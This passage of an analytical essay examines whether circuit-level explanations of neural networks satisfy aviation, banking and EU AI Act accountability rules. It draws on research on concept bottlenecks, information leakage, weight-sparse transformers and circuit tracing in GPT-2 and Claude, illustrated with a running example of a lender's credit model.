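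Neural networks break this chain, as three engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). A network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can trace an individual weight to a written requirement. A standard check on testing also fails. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests run, and a line that no test reaches may reveal a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

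Under a 2024 concept paper from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, developers set requirements for an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded group of hardware and software items that includes at least one trained model and the processing before and after it. The requirements cover matters such as safety, function, connections with other systems and operating conditions. Inside the constituent, EASA supplements the older methods with "learning assurance", evidence that the developer found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on data it was not trained on. Developers therefore trace training data to its origin, where they would once have traced code to a requirement.

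If the lender's system were an aircraft system, the whole transformer would be inside one constituent. A draft international standard takes the same approach. Presenting the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) defined a constituent as one or more models with their data processing, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". Dividing the network further would not reduce the developer's work, because EASA does not let items inside a constituent meet a lower level of assurance. EASA also plans to start by excluding such networks from software at the two most critical levels.

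The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to work case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who are free to ignore the suggestions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins's submission covered the network's design and intended use, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA has also listed properties for which it expects developers to set requirements, such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A developer can measure these on the whole model without identifying any circuits.

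Still, EASA provides the best regulatory quotation in support of component accounts. Pilots need explanations that suit the operation, but EASA expects developers, certification authorities and accident investigators to want "a very detailed level of transparency on the inner function" of the system. Circuit-level accounts may be most useful to investigators, who have months to study a crash. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to explain the system's inner workings, and it lets them manage the remaining risk in other ways.

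The gap between requirements and networks has not closed since then. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies traceability from a system's operating conditions down to its neural networks as a key remaining challenge. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully through a "flow-down of requirements". EASA is also still developing its guidance. The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation's own rules, and in November 2025 EASA proposed rules that reflect the Act's high-risk requirements.

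### Bank models in the United States

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for banks on models of every kind. The new joint guidance appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 11-7 no longer applies, so it can't be cited as a current source of a duty to explain a model. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

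The new guidance is about the model as a whole. A bank that follows it examines the model's design and assumptions, compares its estimates with what happened, and monitors it for deterioration. For the lender's network, the comparison would ask, for instance, whether about 5% of borrowers with a 5% estimate went on to default. (The lender has to use loans it granted for this, so it learns little about applicants above its limit.)

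The agencies write that, when checking a model's design, evaluating the theory behind it may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. A bank could offer a circuit-level account as an interpretability measure, or it could compare the network with a simpler model without examining the network's internals. The guidance uses the word "components" for the parts of a product that a vendor may keep secret from the bank.

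The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI and AI agents from it. The lender's transformer shares its design with language models but estimates default, so the guidance presumably covers it. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies also plan to request information on AI models, including generative ones, so their position may change. Regulation B still requires the lender to give an applicant specific reasons, whatever its supervisors recommend.

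### Who answers for a faulty circuit

Suppose now that the lender bought its system. One company trained a general model on bank transactions, and a vendor adapted it to predict default. An auditor finds the group of neurons that responds to both irregular wages and money sent abroad.

The auditor has found a fault but does not yet know who is responsible for it. The general model may already have linked the two, or the vendor may have created the link by adapting the model with unrepresentative data. Or the vendor may have known about the link and told the lender to remove foreign transfers from the input, but the lender ignored the instruction. The neurons could look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs earlier versions of the model, the training records and the instructions for use.

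The AI Act assigns duties by role. The vendor, as provider, must ensure that the system complies and keep the technical file. The lender, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the lender substantially modifies the system or sells it under its own name, it also takes on the provider's duties. For a medical device such as the insulin pump, the manufacturer counts as the provider when the network is a safety component and goes on the market with the pump under the manufacturer's name.

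Companies in this chain have to share information, which could include a component account. The vendor and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, though some open-source suppliers are exempt. When a new company takes over the provider's role, the original provider must tell the new company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A circuit that confuses irregular wages with foreign transfers would be an example of a known failure mode.

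Product liability law spares the injured person most of the work of tracing the fault. If the network was defective, the patient can hold the pump's manufacturer and the network's supplier jointly liable, and either may have to pay him in full. The origin of the fault matters afterwards, when the company that paid tries to recover money from the other. Even then, a contract may settle the matter, because a manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software supplier.

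The AI Act also requires providers to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of "the management and other staff". Banks can meet this requirement through their existing governance rules. Such a framework is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a map of the network would be, because it identifies people who can answer questions and face consequences.

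For a network trained as a whole, a circuit-level account has the following place in each regime:

| Regime | Unit | Who owes the duty, and to whom | Circuit-level account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system, its design choices and its software components | Provider, to national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance | Useful; known risks belong in the file |
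| AI Act, Article 13 (same dates) | The system's output | Provider, to deployers | Mostly irrelevant, except to explain a known failure |
| AI Act, Article 14 (same dates) | The system in use | Provider and deployer, for the benefit of people the system could harm | Useful if it helps overseers to predict errors |
| Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 8 December 2026) | The product, or an item integrated into it | Manufacturers and certain other suppliers, to the injured person | Useful for rebutting presumptions and for some defences |
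| DO-178C, for conventional aircraft software | Each requirement and the code that implements it | Developer, to the aviation authority | Irrelevant to ordinary code; a network's weights cannot meet the equivalent demand |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | The constituent that contains the network | Developer, to the aviation authority | Useful, especially to accident investigators |
| US model risk guidance (since April 2026) | The model | No enforceable duty; banks use it in dealing with their supervisors | Useful but optional |

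## Networks built in separate stages

The argument's first premise is that a network divides into parts whose boundaries are not arbitrary. This is easiest to defend when an engineer chose the boundaries. The engineer can train one network to turn the raw input into something people can read, and a second to make a decision using only that output. People can then inspect what passes between the two networks in every case, without having to search for it after training.

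### An eye scan in two stages

The best-known system of this kind comes from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It reads a three-dimensional scan of the retina and recommends how urgently the patient needs a specialist (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018, *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*).

A mapping network labels every point in the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. It learned from 877 scans, in each of which clinicians had labelled about three of the 128 slices by hand. A referral network then receives the map but not the scan and gives one of four recommendations: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. It learned from the maps of 14,884 scans, each paired with a clinical label.

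On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best retina specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they had only the scan. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to predict the referral directly from the scan. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so dividing the task did not reduce accuracy.

A clinician can compare the map passed between the two networks with the original scan, and discard the recommendation if the map is plainly wrong, for example because the image was blurred. A regulator could test the two networks separately. It could check the first network's maps against hand-drawn ones, then give the referral network hand-drawn maps to see what it recommends when the map is right.

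Such tests show where a fault lies. When De Fauw and colleagues tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The maps showed that the errors arose because the mapping network had labelled unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina. The team retrained that network with 152 additional scans and left the referral network unchanged. The system was then wrong about only 4 of 116 patients. If two companies had supplied the two networks, the hospital would have known whose network was at fault. An auditor who finds a faulty group of neurons inside a single network rarely learns that much about the source of an error.

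The map shows what the referral network received, but that network is itself a deep network, so nobody can see why a particular patch of fluid led to "urgent". DeepMind's claim that the map gives clinicians insight into the system's "thinking" is therefore overstated. The map uses terms an eye specialist knows, so she can supply a reason from her own training, but that reason may not match what the network computed. The system also runs five copies of each network and averages the 25 results, so a clinician who checks one map has checked only part of the basis for the recommendation.

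Researchers in eye medicine have continued to build two-stage systems. *iERM*, a 2023 system that grades a membrane on the surface of the retina, also maps the scan before classifying it, and graded more accurately than a conventional single-stage classifier. De Fauw and colleagues warned that giving each point in the scan only one label may leave out information that other diagnoses need. They suggested adding channels for continuous quantities such as inflammation. This might well improve the diagnoses, but clinicians would find it harder to tell what a continuous channel contained.

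### Deciding from named concepts

A map of tissue suits a scan, but most decisions need a different kind of join. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a short list of concepts that people already reason with. The model has the form

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where x is the input, g turns it into one score per concept, and f computes the prediction ŷ from those scores alone. For x-rays of arthritic knees there were ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. For photographs of birds there were 112, such as wing colour and beak shape. People have to label the concepts in the training data, though not in new cases.

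A radiologist who thinks the model has scored a smudge as a bone spur can change that score and see what grade the model gives instead. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that accuracy improved substantially. They caution that a correction shows how the model would respond, which may differ from what would happen in the patient's knee.

Suppose the lender rebuilds its network in two stages. The first turns two years of transactions into five scores, including "regular wages" and "stable employment", and the second estimates the chance of default from those scores. An applicant whose employer changed its name may look as if she has changed jobs. She can point this out, and a loan officer can correct the "stable employment" score and run the second stage again. The lender can also write her letter from a list of factors named in advance.

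Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn together, so g also adjusts its scores to improve the final prediction. They compared the results with a standard network that ignores concepts:

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
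|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knees, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. In classifying birds, it reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Joint training had the smallest loss on birds, but it also leaves g less constrained than the other methods do, so a score can more easily encode something other than the concept.

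### Leakage

A score can be accurate and still carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the correct answer. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If the score for bone spurs predicts the arthritis grade better than the actual presence of bone spurs does, the score must contain something besides bone spurs.

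Evidence of leakage appeared within a year of the original paper. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the knee x-rays and birds again and showed that jointly trained models leak. Soon afterwards, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequentially trained models leak too, which was more surprising because their concept stage is trained without the final answers. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), which recounts both results, traces the problem to soft labels (scores between 0 and 1). A soft score probably varies a little with many things in the input, and the second stage can learn to use that variation.

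Ordinary testing doesn't reveal leakage, because it doesn't make the predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men in photographs partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Earlier researchers had proposed giving the second stage only concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer. If it still predicts well, the scores must contain other information. The 2025 paper extends this test to the whole list of concepts. It trains one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's scores, starting with the least relevant concepts, and measures how much better the second classifier predicts.

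A regulator who asked only for a low leakage score could end up preferring a model whose concepts play no part in its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs in a single training run each, on a scale where zero means that a model's concept scores carry no more information about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents concepts more richly, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. The fourth design scored only 0.002 because, unlike the others, it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

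Developers also have a reason to tolerate leakage, because few lists of concepts contain everything that helps predict the answer. Extra information in the scores makes up for what the list omits. Some designs openly include a side channel that lets unlabelled information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that closing such a channel can substantially reduce performance.

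### A score of 0.71 or 0.74

Suppose two applicants have held the same kind of job for the same two years, and their other four scores are identical. One lives in the north of the city and the other in the south. The lender's network doesn't receive their postcodes, but it does receive their card payments, which show where they shop. During joint training, the concept stage has come to score "stable employment" at 0.71 for people who shop in the north and 0.74 for similar people who shop in the south. The later stage, a small network, has learned to respond to the difference:

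| | Northern applicant | Southern applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Employment history | Two years, same job | Two years, same job |
| "Stable employment" score | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Estimated chance of default | 11% | 7% |
| Decision at the 8% limit | Refused | Approved |

The lender writes to the northern applicant that her employment was not stable enough. This is false, because the southern applicant's employment was no more stable. The decisions differed because of where the two women live, which may correlate with ethnic origin. A routine check of the concepts would find nothing wrong, since it counts any value above 0.5 as "yes" and "yes" is correct for both women.

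An auditor could find the leak by comparing the scores of people with the same employment history in different postcodes. She could also vary the score while holding the other four fixed, and ask why a change of 0.03 points moves the estimate by 4 percentage points. The lender could prevent such a jump by replacing the later stage with a weighted sum, in which a change of 0.03 always has the same effect. That would limit the damage, but the score would still carry information about the postcode.

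Converting the score to a yes or no removes this leak. Both applicants count as 1, so they receive the same estimate. If equal numbers of such people live in each half of the city, that estimate is about 9%, the average of 11% and 7%, and the lender refuses them both. The northern applicant is still refused, and the southern applicant loses the loan she would have received before. The lender also loses some legitimate detail, because a score of 0.52 for someone with a patchy record counts the same as 0.98 for someone with twenty years in one job.

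Even a yes-or-no score can leak. A northern applicant with a borderline record might score 0.49 where a similar southern applicant scores 0.52, and rounding turns that small gap into "no" and "yes". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) confirms that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. Rounding does limit how much information they can carry. Five yes-or-no answers have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, whereas one score with two decimal places can take 101 values. With 112 concepts, as in the bird model, the limit is too high to offer much protection. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc fix.

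Independent training is another partial remedy. A later stage trained only on true employment records could not have learned what 0.71 and 0.74 stand for. It would still treat the northern applicant as slightly less stably employed than she is, but that would be an ordinary error in a named factor, and she could dispute it. In Koh's experiments, independent training did about as well as the standard network on the knee task and clearly worse on the bird task. For a lender that has to defend its reasons, it seems the best of the three methods to try first.

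### Experts without known specialities

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each piece of text to a few subnetworks, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. If one expert handled law and another arithmetic, as the name might suggest, a record of the router's choices would be a rough explanation.

The designers fix the boundaries of the experts, but training determines what each one does, and the design doesn't require an expert to handle a subject that people can name. The available evidence is discouraging. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites a study from the same year that found that the units active in these models remain polysemantic. If the lender's network used experts, the lender could report that expert 17 processed an applicant's rent payments, but it would still have to find out what expert 17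 does.

### Networks with most connections removed

A designer can also make a network so sparse that its parts are easy to find, without setting the boundaries between them in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

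The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. One circuit, with just 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

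Another circuit averages over the brackets so far to count how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and correctly predicted mistakes the full model would make as a result. A regulator would value that ability more than a neat diagram. However, each circuit took a researcher about a day to understand, and the team studied only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread across nodes that had other functions.

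These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models will probably never match the most capable ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside of the method, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. Supporters of per-component justification have sometimes been more hopeful. Sengupta and colleagues list sparsity among their design requirements and concede that such constraints reduce raw capacity, but elsewhere in the paper they suggest that designers may be able to preserve capability.

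Small circuits can also misrepresent what a model has learned. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models yield smaller circuits. Drori then looked for a circuit that performed an absurd task, following a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. The deletion procedure had apparently assembled the behaviour from unrelated pieces.

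In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for the circuit using only sentences with one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time. These circuits relied on a shortcut that worked on the chosen sentences. Drori blames the deletion procedure, not sparse training, and grants that OpenAI's gentler way of switching nodes off might have given larger but more faithful circuits. The lender could likewise end up with a circuit that looks fair on the applications used to find it but does not match what the network does with others.

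Two successors from 2026 avoid some of these problems. In July, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined single weights without choosing a task (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026). They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for those places, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. That is a large improvement, but 85% of the sampled weights in the best model still lack a reliable description. Justifying every component would require describing all the weights, and these rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

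In October, Korznikov and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. Their model keeps its weights but lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block act at a time, so each neuron has to specialise. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, against 61% for an ordinary model of equal ability and 50% for guessing. When the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of its confidence. One of them responds to hunger, and reversing it makes "eat" much less likely. But the model keeps a fifth of its original confidence when all 11 are removed, so other neurons must also contribute.

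Networks built in separate stages appear to lose far less capability. Within the range that Korznikov and colleagues tested, a network with 8 active neurons instead of 64 had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to perform equally well. But the model has five layers and was trained only on short children's stories. Nobody knows whether the method would work on a network that predicts default from two years of bank transactions.

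### Models that are readable throughout

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends avoiding the problem by using a model that people can understand from input to output. She and the law professor Brandon Garrett argue for such models in criminal justice in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). For the lender, a glass-box model could be a scorecard that adds points for irregular wages and high repayments, then converts the total into a chance of default. The lender would define "irregular wages" by a written rule, such as counting the months in which wages arrived more than five days late. Anyone could apply this rule by hand, so it could not covertly encode a postcode as a trained score can. The scorecard would also need no separate account of its components.

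Garrett and Rudin call it a myth that such models predict less well, and point to research in which glass-box models did better. As an example of this usual objection, they quote the legal scholar Michael Rich, who wrote in 2016 that an interpretable model is "necessarily simpler—and thus often less accurate". They argue that criminal justice data is full of errors, which lawyers and judges can catch only if they understand how the model uses the data.

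Some of their examples concern secrecy more than complexity. In New York, a federal judge ordered the medical examiner's office to disclose the source code of its DNA software. Doubts emerged about the software's accuracy, and the office later stopped using it. The case is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that a simpler model would have analysed the DNA better.

The loss of accuracy seems to depend mainly on the input. Garrett and Rudin's position is plausible where the data is already a table of meaningful facts, such as a criminal record or a traditional credit file, but much less plausible for images. No one has a written rule for recognising fluid in a retinal scan, and even the two-stage system at Moorfields needs a deep network to draw its map. Raw bank transactions fall somewhere in between. Nubank's relative gain of 1.25% from a network trained on them suggests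 that little accuracy may be at stake in credit, but confirming this would require a comparison with a glass-box model trained on the same customers.

Garrett and Rudin would require the government to justify using anything other than an interpretable "glass box" model in criminal cases. A lender could voluntarily adopt the same rule by building a scorecard first and replacing it with a neural network only if the network is clearly better at predicting default.

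## Circuits found in trained networks

Most companies, including the lender in the running example, train a neural network as a whole. The lender's network has no map or list of concepts in the middle to inspect. An analyst who wants to divide it has to find the parts after training, usually by interfering with components and seeing how the output changes. Researchers have used this approach to explain how a small language model fills in a missing name, and since 2025 they have traced individual answers in much larger models.

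### Ablation and activation patching

To complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" shows how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John". A difference of 3 means that "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John" (e³ ≈ 20).

Ablation switches a component off. Suppose the difference falls from 3 to 1 when the analyst sets one attention head's output to zero. The head seems to matter, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced each output with its average over other sentences. This removes what varies between sentences, such as which name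 a head carries, and keeps what is constant, such as that it carries a name.

The result depends on which cases go into the average. Suppose the lender's analyst ablates the group of neurons that measures irregular wages by replacing its activations with an average. Averaging over all applicants would remove most of what was unusual about the refused woman's wages. Many refused applicants also have irregular wages, so averaging over refused applicants alone would leave much of it in place and make the group look less important than it is.

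Activation patching compares two runs. In the clean run, the sentence about Mary and John gives a difference of 3. For the corrupted run, the analyst changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer, and the difference drops to −1. The analyst then repeats the corrupted run but copies in one head's output from the clean run. If the difference rises to 2, the head has restored

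(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

of the effect.

The percentages restored by patching different components can add up to more than 100%, so the lender could not tell an applicant that a component that restores 75% was responsible for three quarters of her refusal. If one head passes information to another, for example, patching either one might restore 75%. Patching also reveals only components whose activity differs between the two runs, so a component that does the same necessary work in both scores zero.

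### How GPT-2 Small finds the name

Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they call indirect object identification. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

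The team worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a component's effect on chosen later components and leaves its other effects alone. The resulting circuit has 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Group | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about each word to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and record where |
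| Induction heads | Detect the repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

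The evidence for the name movers is strong. Using path patching, the team identified three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) that raised the score of the right name and mostly attended to that name. The team also tested the copying by simulating what each head would output if it attended to various other names. The attended name was among the five most likely words over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Some of the other labels have less support. The team skipped several checks on the duplicate token heads and induction heads because it lacked time, and could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

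Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average output. They considered the circuit faithful if its average logit difference was close to the full model's. It fell short by 0.46, achieving 87% of the full model's performance on this measure.

A faithful circuit can still be missing parts. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that do the same job in parallel. Either of them would pass the test alone, and an analyst who found one might never look for the other. To detect such omissions, the team removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model. If the circuit is complete,

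|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. The differences were small when the team removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full effect of 3.56. So the model can do much of the task in ways that the circuit leaves out.

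A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the model's performance, with a gap of only 0.1. But random removals showed much more easily that it was incomplete. A lender that had to report only faithfulness could therefore get a better score by publishing the less complete explanation.

The account also does not cover the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. Removing any single block except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones left the model unable to do the task.

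Researchers still use this example as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports GPT-2 Small's accuracy on it as 79.7%, far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model rated "Mary" as more likely than "John", even if it rated a third word above both.

### A justification for "Mary"

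Suppose someone had to justify the model's answer component by component. The statement might read:

> The model completed the sentence with "Mary". The duplicate token heads and induction heads detected that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads used this information to reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the name movers copied "Mary" to the output. Two other heads lowered the score for "Mary", but not enough to change the answer. We consider this acceptable because in such sentences the giver is not the recipient.

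Someone who knows that the model relies on a simple rule, choosing the name that occurs only once, can predict where it will go wrong. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the text, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do in the altered sentences.

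Readers learn most from the rule, which fits in one sentence. The attention heads are the evidence that the model follows it. A regulator who doubted the rule would want that evidence, but other readers could skip it.

The two heads that make the right answer less likely are harder to justify. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident and so reduce the loss from its mistakes in training. That would explain why the heads exist, but a lender whose model had similar parts might well have to tell an applicant that some components pushed toward approving her loan and the others outweighed them.

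The justification also works because the reader can check the model's rule against English grammar, which determines the right answer. When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid, so an equally clear account of the model's components would not show whether the refusal was right.

### A fair-lending question at Discover

Golgoon and colleagues applied the same approach to GPT-2 Small with questions about fair lending. They wrote eight short complaints, such as one from a customer who says the lender refused her a higher credit line because she is a single mother. After each complaint, they asked whether it described a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

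The model gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No" in all eight cases, with an average logit difference of 0.81, which made "Yes" a little over twice as likely. But "Yes" was the right answer every time, so a model that always ranked "Yes" higher would have done equally well. Both probabilities were low, with "Yes" between 2% and 4%.

For activation patching, the team needed pairs of prompts with different answers. In one clean prompt, James and Mary have the same income, but James qualifies for $80,000 with a credit score of 600, while Mary qualifies for $40,000 with a score of 800. The corrupted prompt replaces Mary with Joe. The model classifies whether this is a gender-based violation by answering "Yes" or "No". It slightly favoured "Yes" for Mary and "No" for Joe. The logit difference for this clean prompt was 0.010, so "Yes" was about 1% likelier than "No".

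Across these four pairs, the average gap between clean and corrupted prompts was about 0.2, compared with 4 in the worked example about the drink. With a gap of 0.2, a head that moves the logit difference by 0.02 restores 10% of the effect. The heads that stood out (10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 in favour of "Yes", 9.6 and 10.6 against) therefore had a large effect on a very small preference.

Heads 9.6 and 10.7 also belong to the circuit for names, where 9.6 raises the score of the right answer and 10.7 lowers it, the reverse of what they do here. The effect of head 10.7 also reversed within the Discover study. When the team added up each head's direct contribution to the answer on the eight complaints, head 10.7 was among those that lowered the score of "Yes" the most. The prompts and methods differ, so the results do not conflict. But a lender that told a regulator "head 10.7 helps to detect discrimination"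 would be relying on four pairs of prompts about loans for people such as James and Mary.

The patching results may not concern discrimination. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the second borrower's name and pronoun, so the heads could simply be carrying information about that borrower's sex to the end of the text. A model would need this information both to recognise sex discrimination and to discriminate by sex.

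In this study, GPT-2 Small classified complaints and made no lending decisions. The team used no customer data and did not trace a complete circuit. The paper describes the work as a first step and recommends using larger models and prompts on which the model has a clearer preference. This seems right, because explaining how a model does a task is of little use if the model can barely do it.

### Attribution graphs

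Large models have many more heads than GPT-2 Small, and a single head may have several unrelated roles. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method that uses features instead of heads as its units. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), builds a substitute for the model and traces how the substitute arrives at an answer.

The substitute model keeps the original's attention layers but replaces its blocks of neurons with features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team trained these features to reproduce the blocks' outputs. For an 18-layer research model, the largest substitute had 10 million features and predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of test cases. The test left out easy cases, in which the original was more than 80% confident.

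The substitute is wrong half the time, so an account of it would be of little use without corrections, which the team makes separately for each prompt. If the original neurons produce a value of 10 at some point and the features produce 8, the method adds an "error node" worth 2. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But an error node has no inputs, and nobody can interpret it. It is like an entry for unexplained differences in a company's accounts, which makes the totals match without showing where the money went.

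The team then draws an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature, an error, a word of the prompt or a possible answer, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another. In one representative graph, features accounted for 80% of the inputs to the important nodes, and errors for the rest. On a stricter measure, which counts only complete explanations, the graph scored 61%. The full graphs are too large to read, so the team deletes the least influential nodes, which usually makes the graphs about ten times smaller but loses another 20% of the behaviour explained.

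In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It showed that the model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

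Because the graph describes the substitute model, the team checked it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, and a regulator could have someone repeat the experiment. A lender with such a graph could replace the features for "irregular wages" with those for "regular wages" inside its network and see whether the estimate fell.

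However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the method worked equally well on credit decisions, a lender that refused 1,000 people could satisfactorily explain its decision to about 250 of them, although the law gives all 1,000 the same right to an explanation.

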